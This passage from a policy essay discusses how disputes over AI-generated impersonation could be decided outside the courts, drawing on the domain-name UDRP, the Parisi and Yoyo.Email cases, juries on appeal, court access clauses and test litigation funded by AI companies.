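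Another possibility is to have juries decide disputes instead of arbitrators. Post, a law professor, thinks this should happen in cybersquatting cases, though he accepts that private institutions can write good rules for them. A jury of ordinary people could be quite good at judging whether viewers would take the minister's song seriously. It would be slower and more expensive to assemble than a single panelist, so it would make more sense on appeal than in every case.

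#### A way into court

To avoid the problem Yoyo.Email faced, the procedure's terms could at least expressly promise users that anyone who loses may bring a claim in their home courts, and that the platform will follow the judgment. The comedian could then sue under the contract, even in a country with no special law about AI impersonation. The terms would need to allow more than ten business days to file the claim, and perhaps provide some money for legal fees. The promise wouldn't bind a judge who thought the court lacked jurisdiction, and the minister, who has no contract with the comedian, might refuse to appear.

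Some governments might prefer to certify the panels themselves, as EU regulators do with dispute bodies. Certification would give the panels some public authority without waiting for a treaty, but only where governments had certified them.

### The first cases in court

Court rulings soon provided better evidence about the procedure's legitimacy than any argument about its design. *Parisi* came less than two years after ICANN adopted the UDRP, and within four years American courts had established that panel decisions weren't final. English domain holders waited until 2015 for a clear answer, in *Yoyo.Email*, which is too long for a new procedure to leave its users uncertain.

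AI companies could get answers earlier by paying for test cases. An independent office would have to choose the cases, because the companies would pick ones they expected to win. It would select a few contested decisions in each of several countries, preferably ones where the loser had a serious argument, and the companies would cover the loser's legal costs whatever the result. The cases would show whether courts accept a clause that users can't negotiate, whether they will hear a loser's claim, and whether they decide the dispute afresh.

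If courts struck out the clause as unfair to consumers, the companies would have to redesign the procedure or limit it to countries that allow it. If courts accepted the clause but treated the panel's decision as final, the procedure would be easier to enforce but harder to justify, because one panelist could permanently silence the comedian after a few days' work. Ideally, courts would accept the clause, hear challenges from the losing parties and still agree with the panels most of the time.
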